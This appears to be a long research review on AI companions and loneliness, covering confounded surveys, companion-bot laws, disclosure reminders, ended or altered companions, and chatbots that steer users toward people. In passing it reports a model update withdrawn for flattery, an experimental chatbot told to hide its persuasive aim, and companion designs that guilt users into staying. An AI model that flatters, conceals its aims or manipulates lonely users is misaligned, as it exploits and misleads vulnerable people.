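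The 1.2-point gap in the Guangzhou result is about 0.7 standard deviations in that sample, or seven times the effect of giving up AI for two weeks in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. None of the trials that lasted for weeks suggests that a chatbot could reduce loneliness that much, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the people who used AI for company and those who didn't.

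Chen and colleagues recruited through health centres and community activities, where the most isolated people are less likely to turn up. They report associations and don't claim that AI caused the difference in loneliness. The survey gives some support to both philosophies. Using AI for company was associated with less loneliness, but among users, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on AI, even after adjustment for how often they used it.

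Users' own accounts also emphasise gains. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of the 15 Replika users said their companion filled gaps that human relationships often could not fill reliably. They saw it as a supplement to people. They may be right, but it would be hard for them to notice if they were contacting other people less.

For some people, the human contact available to them is the problem. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot* analyses public discussion of AI intimacy on YouTube. Some commenters who defended companions described relationships they felt unable to leave safely, exclusion they linked to being neurodivergent, or isolation after migrating. The researchers could not check these accounts. If they are accurate, a companion that took time away from a frightening partner would count as displacement under the usual definition, but few people would call it harmful.

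### How one useless companion could look harmful or helpful

Most of these surveys questioned people once. Such a cross-sectional survey can make a companion look harmful or helpful even if it has no effect, depending on who chooses to use it.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of them lonely, and an AI companion that has no effect on anybody. Lonely people might be more likely than others to try it, or they might be less likely, perhaps because nobody is around to show them how it works.

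| | Lonely people try it more | Lonely people try it less |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely adults who use it (of 200) | 60 | 10 |
| Other adults who use it (of 800) | 80 | 160 |
| Share of users who are lonely | 43% | 6% |
| Share of non-users who are lonely | 16% | 23% |

In the first town, loneliness leads people to use the companion, which researchers call reverse causation, so a survey would make the companion appear to cause loneliness. In the second town, a survey would make it appear to cure loneliness.

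The first version is plausible for Character.AI, where Zhang and colleagues found that people with small networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. The second is plausible for older people in Guangzhou, where 49% of college-educated respondents used AI for company, compared with 27% of those with primary schooling or less. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education and for confidence with smartphone apps, but not for how outgoing people were or how lonely they had been before they started using AI.

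Selection could even explain why the gap in Guangzhou was widest among poorly connected people. An older man with a large family may have a grandson who sets up the app for him, whatever his temperament. A man with few relatives has to find and learn it himself. Those who manage may be unusually curious and resilient, and might have been less lonely than their neighbours even without the app.

The surveys also used different comparison groups. Zhang and colleagues compared people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship with people who used it for other reasons, such as entertainment. Chen and colleagues compared companion users with all other respondents, including people who used no AI. Both results could be correct if an older person who takes up AI for company is better off than one who uses no AI but worse off than one who uses it for fun.

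Researchers disagree about what role loneliness plays. Chen and colleagues treat it as the outcome, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as one part of well-being. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, treats it as a possible step between using ChatGPT and well-being. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes analysed the MIT survey of 404 regular companion users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use mattered more.

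Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, but not completely. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey found links in both directions, so reverse causation probably explains some of the association but may not explain all of it. A randomised trial among isolated people could settle whether companions displace human contact, provided it recorded how often participants saw other people.

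### Could companions deepen social inequality?

Qiyang Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companions could displace human contact. For example, people with plenty of friends might use a companion in addition to human company, while people with few friends might use it instead of company they could have found. The second group would then fall further behind in the relationships that bring practical help, introductions and someone to notice when they are ill.

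Some evidence fits the view that AI companions displace human contact. People with small networks are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and there is no sign in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' survey that it makes up for the friends they lack. But this does not prove that companions stop isolated people from finding company.

The loss may also extend beyond the user. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when someone turns to an AI companion, friends and relatives lose company too. It draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that taking part in social life sustains trust and mutual help across a community. If lonely people's friends are often lonely themselves, the loss would fall mainly on the people it would hurt most. A widower might be content to spend his evenings with a companion, while an old friend who also lives alone no longer hears from him.

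But companions could also narrow the gap if they give some comfort to people who would otherwise have none. Inequality could then come from who gets to use them. The Guangzhou respondents with the least schooling were the least likely to use AI for company, so they would have been the most likely to miss any benefit.

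## What do reminders, time limits and bans do to users?

The people in those studies could use AI companions as much as they liked, but several governments now require companies to interrupt that use and, for minors, to forbid some of it. Most of these rules are new, so there is little direct evidence of how they affect users. The best indirect evidence comes from experiments on AI labels, the longer record of limits on gambling and phone use, and the reactions of people who have already lost an AI companion.

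### What the law requires

New York's companion law requires companies to tell users of every age, at least every three hours, that the companion is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion," as Higley reports in *Ask the expert* (2026). California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows to be minors, and the message must also suggest a break. The company must tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the widower lived in New York and talked from nine until midnight, he would get the three-hour reminder as he was saying goodnight.

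Twelve states now have laws of this kind, nine of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found two duties in all of them. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must have a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and referring people to crisis services. Ten of the laws add protections for minors. These typically require companies to take reasonable steps to block sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use, and to give parents control over screen time. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

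New York's first law had no special protections for minors, but on 28 October 2026 the governor signed a second law that adds them. From 1 January 2027, it bars companions from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions or have a real relationship with the child. It also bans flattery and encouraging secrecy. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a court could award damages or shut the chatbot down. It also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who points out that the law leaves several terms vague or undefined. Flattery, for example, may be hard to distinguish from friendliness.

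China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, require more of companies that serve adults. The full text is in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Companies may not make replacing human contact or inducing dependence a goal of their service. They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text this reminder applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to dependent users. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, companies must also display a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI. Minors may not have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion.

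Other Chinese rules would suit a harm-reduction designer. When a user asks to leave, the company must end the session promptly and may not try to keep them talking. It must let people copy their chat histories and, where possible, warn them before it closes the service. The rules also encourage companionship services for older people. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the law dean Chen Liang predicts that companies will move away from maximising engagement. Fines alone are unlikely to make them do so, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and applies only where someone's life or health has suffered. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would cost a large company far more.

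| Duty | Where it applies | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reminders that the companion is not human | New York; California for minors; China for users who seem dependent | Restriction |
| Reminders about time or breaks | China; California for minors | Restriction |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors | China | Restriction |
| Screen-time controls for parents | China and most of the twelve states | Restriction |
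| No flattery or encouragement of secrecy with minors | New York from 2027 | Harm reduction |
| A procedure for suicidal users | All twelve states; China | Harm reduction, with redirection to crisis help |
| Easy exit, copies of chats, notice of closure | China | Harm reduction |

The rules rarely require companies to connect users with other people except in emergencies. American companies must refer suicidal users to crisis services, and Chinese companies must contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. None of these duties requires a company to help an ordinary lonely adult meet people, and such an adult will mostly notice the reminders.

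Many adults may not see even those, because they use a general assistant. China's rules exclude work assistants and study tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether the rules apply once someone starts confiding in one. Most of the American laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

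### Does it help to remind people that a chatbot is not human?

The case for reminders is that people become too attached to a chatbot partly because they lose sight of what it is, so reminding them should weaken the attachment. The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this in a journal article in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Some of the argument's premises have much better support than others.

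The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI holds up well when tested. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI that argued for a government policy. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label beforehand and a banner throughout the chat, while another saw neither. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

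The next premise is that knowing a companion is artificial does not stop people from becoming attached to it. Teenagers' accounts support this. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found that users felt guilt, obligation and grief towards companions they knew to be artificial. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot, with any effect smaller than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. But participants had little chance to become attached in two to six turns of conversation about public policy. The teenagers' accounts show only that people can be attached to a companion they know is artificial. The teenagers might have been more attached if they had believed the companion was human.

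Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that something that isn't human won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, so reminding users that the chatbot isn't human might lead them to confide more and feel closer to it.

Research supports each of these links separately, but that does not show that a reminder sets off the whole chain. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the first premise. If users learn nothing new from reminders, it is unclear why they would confide more after one. Perhaps a fact can influence people more when they see it on the screen than when they know it but aren't thinking about it, but then a reminder might also weaken attachment, as the lawmakers hope.

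Reminders might also hurt. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't real, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox." Laestadius says that a reminder could make an isolated person feel even more alone. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, several studies found that people felt less satisfied with a supportive reply, and saw less empathy in it, when it was labeled as AI rather than human. This evidence is indirect, because those labels changed what people believed about the author, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year already knows it is an AI.

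The most serious claim is that reminders could contribute to suicide if a user concludes that he can join the companion only by leaving this world. Campos-Castillo points to a young person's final message expressing such a wish. She also told Higley about two teenagers who had used chatbots regularly and had written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to other realities. She says it is unclear whether the community led them to risky chatbot use or other troubles caused both. None of this shows that a reminder prompted the wish, but a company would lose little by withholding routine reminders during a crisis as a precaution.

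The evidence that reminders do little is fair, but the evidence that they do harm is much weaker. A trial that randomly assigned companion users to different reminders would test both claims. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on the wording and timing of reminders, and they accept that reminders may be useful in some settings. They expect a reminder to do less damage in a light conversation than when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness.

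### The case for telling people anyway

People have reason to want to know what they are talking to, even if knowing does not change how they feel. A widow who tells a companion about her savings or her health should know that no person is listening. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the AI, but 1–2% did not say it was one. Some of them may have answered carelessly. But people with dementia or delusions might recognise a chatbot less reliably than these participants, who had signed up for online research.

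That is a good argument for telling users clearly, once, that they are talking to an AI, and for banning chatbots from claiming to be human, as Washington's law does for users of all ages. It is a weaker argument for repeating the reminder every three hours. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, without prescribing a particular design.

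Disclosure may do more when it tells users something they don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no label, 13.1 when they saw the AI label, and only 6.3 when they saw both the label and the instructions.

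A companion company could likewise tell users that it designed the character to seek longer conversations, or that it earns more when they stay. Nobody in the experiment was lonely or fond of the chatbot, so the effect might be much smaller among companion users. It might also fade as people got used to the notice, and a company could mislead users about its aims. People who saw the instructions also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. A supporter of discouragement might welcome that, but a harm-reduction designer would want to know whether lonely users found the chatbot less comforting as a result.

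### Limits in gambling and phone use

Gambling operators have used pop-up messages for years, and these change behaviour in the short term. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found an average effect of about 0.5 standard deviations on gambling behaviour and 0.4 on beliefs about gambling. If the effect on behaviour carried over to AI companions, it would be large for such a simple measure.

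The effect of pop-up messages on gamblers probably wouldn't carry over to users of AI companions. It varied widely between studies, some of them done in laboratories. In *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (2014), Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths examined real online slot machines that displayed a message after 1,000 games in a row. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the operator introduced the message, but they were still only about 1% of those who played that long. A two-hour reminder is also meant for the heaviest users, who may be the least likely to act on it.

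Deposit limits let gamblers cap the money they pay in. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, randomly prompted some of 4,328 online gamblers to set one. Prompted gamblers were more likely to set a limit, but they lost about as much money as unprompted gamblers. Since they could choose any amount, many may have picked a limit too high to affect them.

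Self-exclusion is a stronger measure, in which a gambler asks the operator to lock him out. *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2019) tested a one-week exclusion among 60 people. It found no reduction in the time or money they spent gambling two weeks after the start, though they reported less craving after two months. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Gamblers can also use another site during an exclusion. A companion user could open another app, although he would not find the same companion there.

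There is better evidence for limits on phone use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting their own daily time limits. This group's use of social media, web browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid them to use the limits, which suggests that many people want to use their phones less than they do. The researchers paid another group to cut down, and its use fell by 39% while the payments lasted and stayed somewhat lower afterwards.

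These people chose their own limits, and a limit imposed on someone who doesn't want it could work differently. A 16% cut would take the widower from three hours a night to about two and a half. Under a harm reduction approach, that would not be a success in itself. Most of this research measures only minutes or money, so it doesn't show whether people's lives improved. The two-week paid break from AI reduced loneliness slightly, but the participants had volunteered and few of them were using AI for company.

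Critics of "responsible gambling" also object to tools like these. *A Science-Based Framework for Responsible Gambling* (Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, 2004), which many operators and governments have drawn on, leaves the final decision to gamble with an informed individual. *Moving on from responsible gambling* (Livingstone and Rintoul, 2020) argues that this language shifts the blame for harm onto gamblers. If the operator offers a limit and a helpline and a customer still loses his house, he appears to have failed to use them, while the operator can go on selling a game designed for long, fast play.

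A company could do the same with a companion. After two hours, it might show a pop-up advising a break, then have the character say how much it will miss the user. If the user stays, the company can say that it warned him. This is a strong objection to using such tools in place of safer design, but a weaker one to the tools themselves, since the phone experiment shows that people make good use of limits they choose. China's ban on obstructing users who want to leave and New York's ban on flattering minors both put the duty on the company, whatever settings the user chooses.

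### When the companion disappears

The most severe restriction removes a companion or something users valued in it. Companies also do this for reasons of their own. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. The reasons included safety or legal compliance (a category that covers copyright claims and app-store rules) in 15 cases, business reasons in 11, and ordinary product development in 5. The company gave no adequate notice in 20 cases and offered no practical help, such as a refund or a way to export conversations, in 22.

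In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without an announcement, amid regulatory and safety concerns. Users could still talk to their companions, but described them as "cold," "hollow" or "lobotomized." To someone who had spent a year in what felt like a marriage, the partner now seemed to be somebody else, which made it hard to see the change as the loss of one feature.

Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it closed later that year, but no help with the transition. Jaime Banks studied 58 of them. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the study, people often described the closure as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some users held digital funerals.

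Replacing a companion's personality with a safer one can still feel like a loss to people who were attached to the old one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The company saw this as an upgrade, but many users had come to see GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested under the slogan #Keep4o. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company might still want to change a companion that people like, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made the model too flattering.

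Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was the clearest attempt at protection. The company announced it in October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed. It first limited under-18s to two hours a day, then removed their access in late November, and some users called the ban "absolute hell."

Adults on the same service have since learned that their companions also depend on the company's finances. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said that a buyer had won the platform at auction and that the service would keep running. The sale still needed court approval. The new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

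Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities around 19 of the disruptions. They used software to estimate the daily share of posts expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the emotional tone of language about grief. They compared the two weeks after each disruption with the 90 days before it, and allowed for trends in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the disruptions should not have affected. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and the language of grief became more intense. On several measures the rise was larger when the disruption took away something the relationship had depended on, or when the company had offered no help with the transition.

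This is good evidence that sudden changes upset some users badly, but it can't show how many. People who don't mind an update have no reason to write about it, while someone who has never posted before may do so on the day his companion vanishes. The share of distressed posts could therefore jump even if most users felt about the same as before. The choice of cases also skews the result, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was a record of people reacting badly to it.

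Distress after a ban doesn't show that the ban was a mistake. A teenager may be miserable for two weeks after losing a companion and better off six months later, or may lose the one thing that was helping. The Reddit data stop after 14 days, so they can't distinguish these cases, but they do suggest that companies could carry out a ban less harmfully. In an experiment by Kim and others that Do and colleagues cite, people warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people cut off suddenly, and the difference was greater among those who were more attached. A week's notice costs a company very little, and China's rules now require some notice where the company can give it.

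### Endings that people choose

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied why some people get over a lost companion and others don't. They used an AI model to search about 308,000 posts in five Reddit communities for accounts of endings, then read around 800 posts closely.

Many users distinguished between the companion and the technology that ran it. A man might believe that "she" was still intact but trapped behind the company's new safety filter. He might then try to get her back by pasting old conversations into the chatbot, moving her "essence" to another service or looking for ways around the filter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the loss was reversible often became stuck in such attempts. One user kept restoring a companion from saved letters and memories, only to watch her "glitch, and die again." People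 who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

Under a partial restriction, a companion that still answers, but in a colder or more guarded voice, may keep a user hoping and trying to repair the relationship. A complete closure hurts, but at least the user knows it has happened. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compare the first situation to what psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, such as a relative with advanced dementia.

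Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to do better. They asked for less help, tried less often to get the companion back and more often wrote about the relationship as finished. One user set firm rules against returning for a last message or looking for a replacement, and stressed not facing it alone. Another said that a companion had helped her realise she was transgender and given her the confidence to come out. She left because she wanted to live that life rather than hide "in a digital space."

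Poonsiriwong and colleagues attribute this to people who leave by choice knowing who ended the relationship and why, so they have no reason to fight a company or try to rescue a hidden companion. That is plausible, but it may not be the main reason. People who choose to leave may already have been less attached, or have had more in their lives outside the app. Those who leave and then go back may never write a farewell post. Leaving by choice can also still be painful. One married father deleted an app in which he played a prince with a devoted female knight because the story was taking over his thoughts, then wrote, "Now I feel empty."

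Reddit posts also give an incomplete picture here. Someone who deletes a companion and feels fine will probably stop visiting a forum about it, so the posts may leave out many of the people who quit most easily. More than half of the posts originally collected had been deleted or were empty. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found very little discussion of safety measures aimed at minors, so their study provides the least evidence about the users whom lawmakers restrict most.

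Even so, the results favour giving adults ways to stop rather than forcing them to. A company could let users set a date for ending the relationship, keep a copy of the conversations and say goodbye. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed prototypes in which the companion is a cloud, which people expect to drift away. When the user makes progress with other people, such as by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the cloud suggests that the relationship might be ending. They have not tested whether this helps, and the ending is no longer purely the user's idea if the companion suggests it.

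They also acknowledge that this kind of ending depends on the user having something to move on to. The transgender user had a new life to begin, but the widower might close the app and be as alone as he was before he installed it.

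## Can a companion lead isolated people to human contact?

Redirection aims to give the widower something to move on to. The invitation to Thursday's club helps him only if he goes, finds someone he wants to talk to, and comes home less lonely. As an invented example, suppose 100 users receive such a prompt. If 40 act on it, 24 of those find someone they want to talk to, and 12 of those become less lonely, redirection helps 12 of the 100.

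No trial appears to have given people a companion chatbot designed to direct them towards other people and then measured how much human contact they had. Guingrich and Graziano tested ordinary chat with Replika, and they measured how people felt about their social lives, not how often they saw anyone. Other chatbot trials did record time spent with people, but they varied the chatbot's voice, topic or flattery. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) found only seven suitable randomised trials of technology of any kind, with 580 participants in total. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from programmes that people run.

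### Five ways to redirect someone

The simplest method is to suggest contacting someone the user already knows. The companion asks whom he misses, checks that he would like to hear from them, and proposes a small reason to get in touch, such as sharing an old photograph. It might help him write the message and ask a few days later what happened. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people, has a similar feature for health. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that users can name people they want the robot to contact about their progress on goals such as exercising more. ElliQ's maker says the robot does nothing without the user's permission.

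Some people know whom to call but dread the conversation. A woman who wants to ring her estranged brother could tell the companion what she fears he will say and have it play him. She could try an opening sentence, revise it after hearing the reply, and practise with a less friendly version of him before choosing a day to ring. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed similar role-play, limited in scope and clearly labelled as fiction so that it doesn't become a relationship of its own. They cite early evidence that people carry skills from chatbot practice into real conversations, but they haven't tested their own design. A flattering chatbot would prepare her poorly, since her brother may be harder to win over.

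Small social goals suit people for whom even a phone call is too much. The user might greet a neighbour one week, ask her a question the next, and later invite her in for coffee. The companion suggests a harder step only after an easier one has gone well, and returns to an easier one after a setback. The right goal may depend on what the person used the chatbot for. The Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues collected suggest that finding a substitute activity helps most when someone is absorbed in role-play.

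A company with millions of users could also introduce them to one another. It would ask both people for consent, match them by interests and free hours, suggest a first topic, and then keep the companion out of the conversation. Li and colleagues did much of this by hand for first-year students, with better results than a chatbot. Two very lonely strangers may be harder to match. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of more than 6,000 people in which lonely people tended to know other lonely people, and those around them grew lonelier over time. The company would also have to keep out swindlers, who could use the introductions to find isolated people.

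Referral means sending the user to a local group or service. In health care this is called social prescribing. A link worker asks a lonely patient what he enjoys and what keeps him at home, finds a group that might suit him, and helps him join. *Psychological Frailty in Later Life* argues that a referral doesn't count as an intervention unless it includes a suitable match, practical access and follow-up. A chatbot that only gives out a club's telephone number would not meet that standard.

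### Do people follow the suggestion?

Prompts can irritate people. ElliQ suggests a conversation or activity several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*). *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. A companion that brought up the club every evening could easily get the same reaction.

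People may also turn down a stranger when they already have a caller they like. Masi and colleagues describe a 1991 trial by Heller and others in which staff phoned participants every week for ten weeks. The researchers then assigned some participants to keep their staff calls and 125 to exchange calls with another participant instead. Everyone with staff calls stayed, but 27 of the 125 (22%) declined to take part. This is a fair parallel to moving someone from a dependable companion to a stranger. The result is mildly encouraging because most agreed, although the researchers had found the other person for them.

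People seem to drop out of social prescribing at a similar rate. *A controlled evaluation of social prescribing on loneliness for adults in Queensland* compared 63 lonely adults who had a link worker with 51 who had only their doctor's usual care. After eight weeks, 79% of those with a link worker remained. Loneliness fell only in that group, by a small to moderate amount. But the researchers did not assign people at random, so the patients with link workers may already have been keener to meet people.

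Recruitment can be a problem as well as dropout. *An exploratory randomised trial investigating feasibility, potential impact and cost effectiveness* tested link workers for patients with several illnesses in deprived urban areas. It recruited 251 patients, short of its target of 600. The trial took place during the Covid pandemic, which probably explains some of the shortfall. Its main outcomes were quality of life and mental health, not loneliness.

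All these people had at least agreed to join a study. A companion would also prompt users who had never asked for help meeting anyone, so a smaller share would probably act on the prompts.

### How much does human contact help?

Masi and colleagues pooled 20 randomised trials of loneliness programmes and found an average reduction of 0.20 standard deviations. On the full UCLA scale, that would lower someone's score from about 41 to just under 40, whereas healthy older people in another survey averaged 31.5. Fourteen of the 20 trials found no clear change. Studies without random assignment reported roughly twice the benefit, perhaps because people join a programme when they are loneliest, or because outgoing people volunteer.

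A much larger review by Lasgaard and colleagues, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), is more encouraging. It covers 280 studies. Across its 122 randomised trials, loneliness fell by 0.50 standard deviations, or about four points on the UCLA scale, and the benefit was about as large one to six months later. But the reviewers rate their confidence in these estimates as low or very low, and they could not tell whom the programmes help most. *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*, by Danvers, gives the review's results by type of programme.

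| Type of programme | Fall in loneliness, Masi and colleagues | Fall in loneliness, Lasgaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological, such as changing how people think about others | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| More chances to meet people | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Social skills | None | 0.42 |
| Support, such as befriending | 0.16 | 0.32 |

(Figures are in standard deviations.)

Psychological programmes rank highest in both reviews. Masi and colleagues attribute this to how loneliness changes people's expectations. Lonely people tend to watch for signs of rejection and trust others less, and they may then behave in ways that make rejection more likely. UChicago Medicine's *Meet the newest health risk* reports that co-author John Cacioppo concluded that effective help is less about providing company than about changing how lonely people see and treat others. Four trials of psychological programmes and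 two of extra chances to meet people are limited evidence for that conclusion. In the newer review, choirs, community groups and similar activities did nearly as well as therapy.

Befriending, in which somebody visits or calls regularly, is in the least effective category in the newer review. Group programmes reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations and individual ones by 0.31. *The effectiveness of interventions to prevent loneliness and social isolation*, which covers older people living at home, reports a benefit in six of its ten better-quality studies, and all six used groups or a mixture of methods. So the widower's club may help him more than a weekly visitor would, although trials of groups enrol people who are willing to join one.

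Prompting lonely users to meet more people may do little for many of them. Bennett describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely, socially isolated, or both. Only around 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious lack of company.

A companion might help isolated people by helping them question what they expect from the people they already see. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* tested a ten-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits, among 243 lonely adults. Compared with a waiting list, the course lowered loneliness by 0.57 standard deviations and also reduced social avoidance and sensitivity to rejection. People with a human guide did better than those who got automated messages, by 0.42 standard deviations. A modern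 chatbot can do far more than send automated messages, but nobody has shown that it can match a human guide.

### What keeps people at home

For people who can't leave the house to attend a club, phone calls are the obvious alternative, but their record is mixed. Psychiatric News' *Brief lay delivered phone interventions can reduce loneliness among older adults* describes a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which older people trained as lay counsellors delivered sessions by phone. In an earlier trial that Masi and colleagues include, a social worker phoned older people who were isolated, depressed or struggling with daily tasks. The weekly calls continued for a median of eight months and made almost no difference to loneliness (0.09 standard deviations), though a trial with 61 participants could have missed a moderate benefit.

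Masi and colleagues also describe older residents of cheap hotels who mostly stayed in their rooms because of disability and fear of crime. When a programme offered blood pressure checks in the lobby, residents began to talk to one another and discovered shared interests. An invitation to have your blood pressure taken is easier to accept than one to make friends, so a companion could likewise suggest a repair café or a flu clinic instead of a "social group."

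For disabled people, the obstacle may be a bus that doesn't run or a hall where they can't hear. *Psychological Frailty in Later Life* lists transport, cost, hearing, language and caring duties among the things that can decide whether a referral works. A companion could check the bus times and ask about a hearing loop before it mentions a group, but it can't provide transport where there is none.

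Relatives could also rely on the companion to provide company in their place. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, De Freitas warns that if companions seem useful, older people may get less human contact and start to see themselves as a burden. A daughter who hears that her housebound father has a companion to talk to may feel less urgency about visiting, and prompting him to seek human contact will not change how she feels.

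Bereavement causes a different kind of loneliness. In the 1970s the sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished emotional loneliness, the lack of one close person, from social loneliness, the lack of a circle of friends. A club may ease social loneliness but leave a widower missing his wife as much as before. Most researchers measure the two kinds together because they overlap so much in practice, so it is hard to say how often clubs fall short in this way. Loneliness did reportedly fall in early programmes designed for bereaved people.

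Rehearsal and small goals could help socially anxious people the most, but pushing them too soon may also do them the most harm. Masi and colleagues describe a study of 134 students in which bad interactions affected mood for longer than good ones did. Someone who goes to a party and spends it alone may be slower to accept the next invitation.

Some people have good reason to avoid those closest to them. "Why not call your mother?" is a cruel suggestion to a man whose mother threw him out for being gay. He needs to meet other people who suit him. Hayes, Sharman and colleagues (2024), in *Link workers' and clients' perspectives*, interviewed 15 link workers and 15 clients in Australia. They found that joining a group where clients fitted in and could share an identity with the others meaningfully improved their well-being. A companion would at least avoid the worst mistakes if it asked users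 whom they trust before suggesting anyone to contact.

### Video calls and ElliQ

The Amazon Echo study of people living alone comes closest to testing whether a machine can direct people to human contact, because its set activities included calling friends or family. *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, the study's published report, found that social support improved more with video devices than with audio-only ones. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that median loneliness fell by 0.45 with video and 0.15 with audio over the 12 weeks, from an overall starting average of 1.85.

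Seeing a relative's face could plausibly explain the difference, but a screen also makes games and meditation more engaging, and these figures don't separate the effect of the calls from that of the other activities. There was also no group without a device, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The participants also had somebody to call.

ElliQ has reached far more people, and the claims for it are much bolder. New York's Office for the Aging gave it to more than 800 residents in a pilot, and ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reported a "95% reduction in loneliness." The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) attributes a different claim to ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, that 95% of participants reported some decrease in loneliness. That figure would include people who felt only very slightly less lonely.

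Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuition Robotics, trace New York's number to 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. Their own figures come from a survey that 173 of 278 users completed, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* gives 95.9% for what appears to be the same survey, probably because it counts milder answers too. The robot itself asked the questions, there was no comparison group, and those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't.

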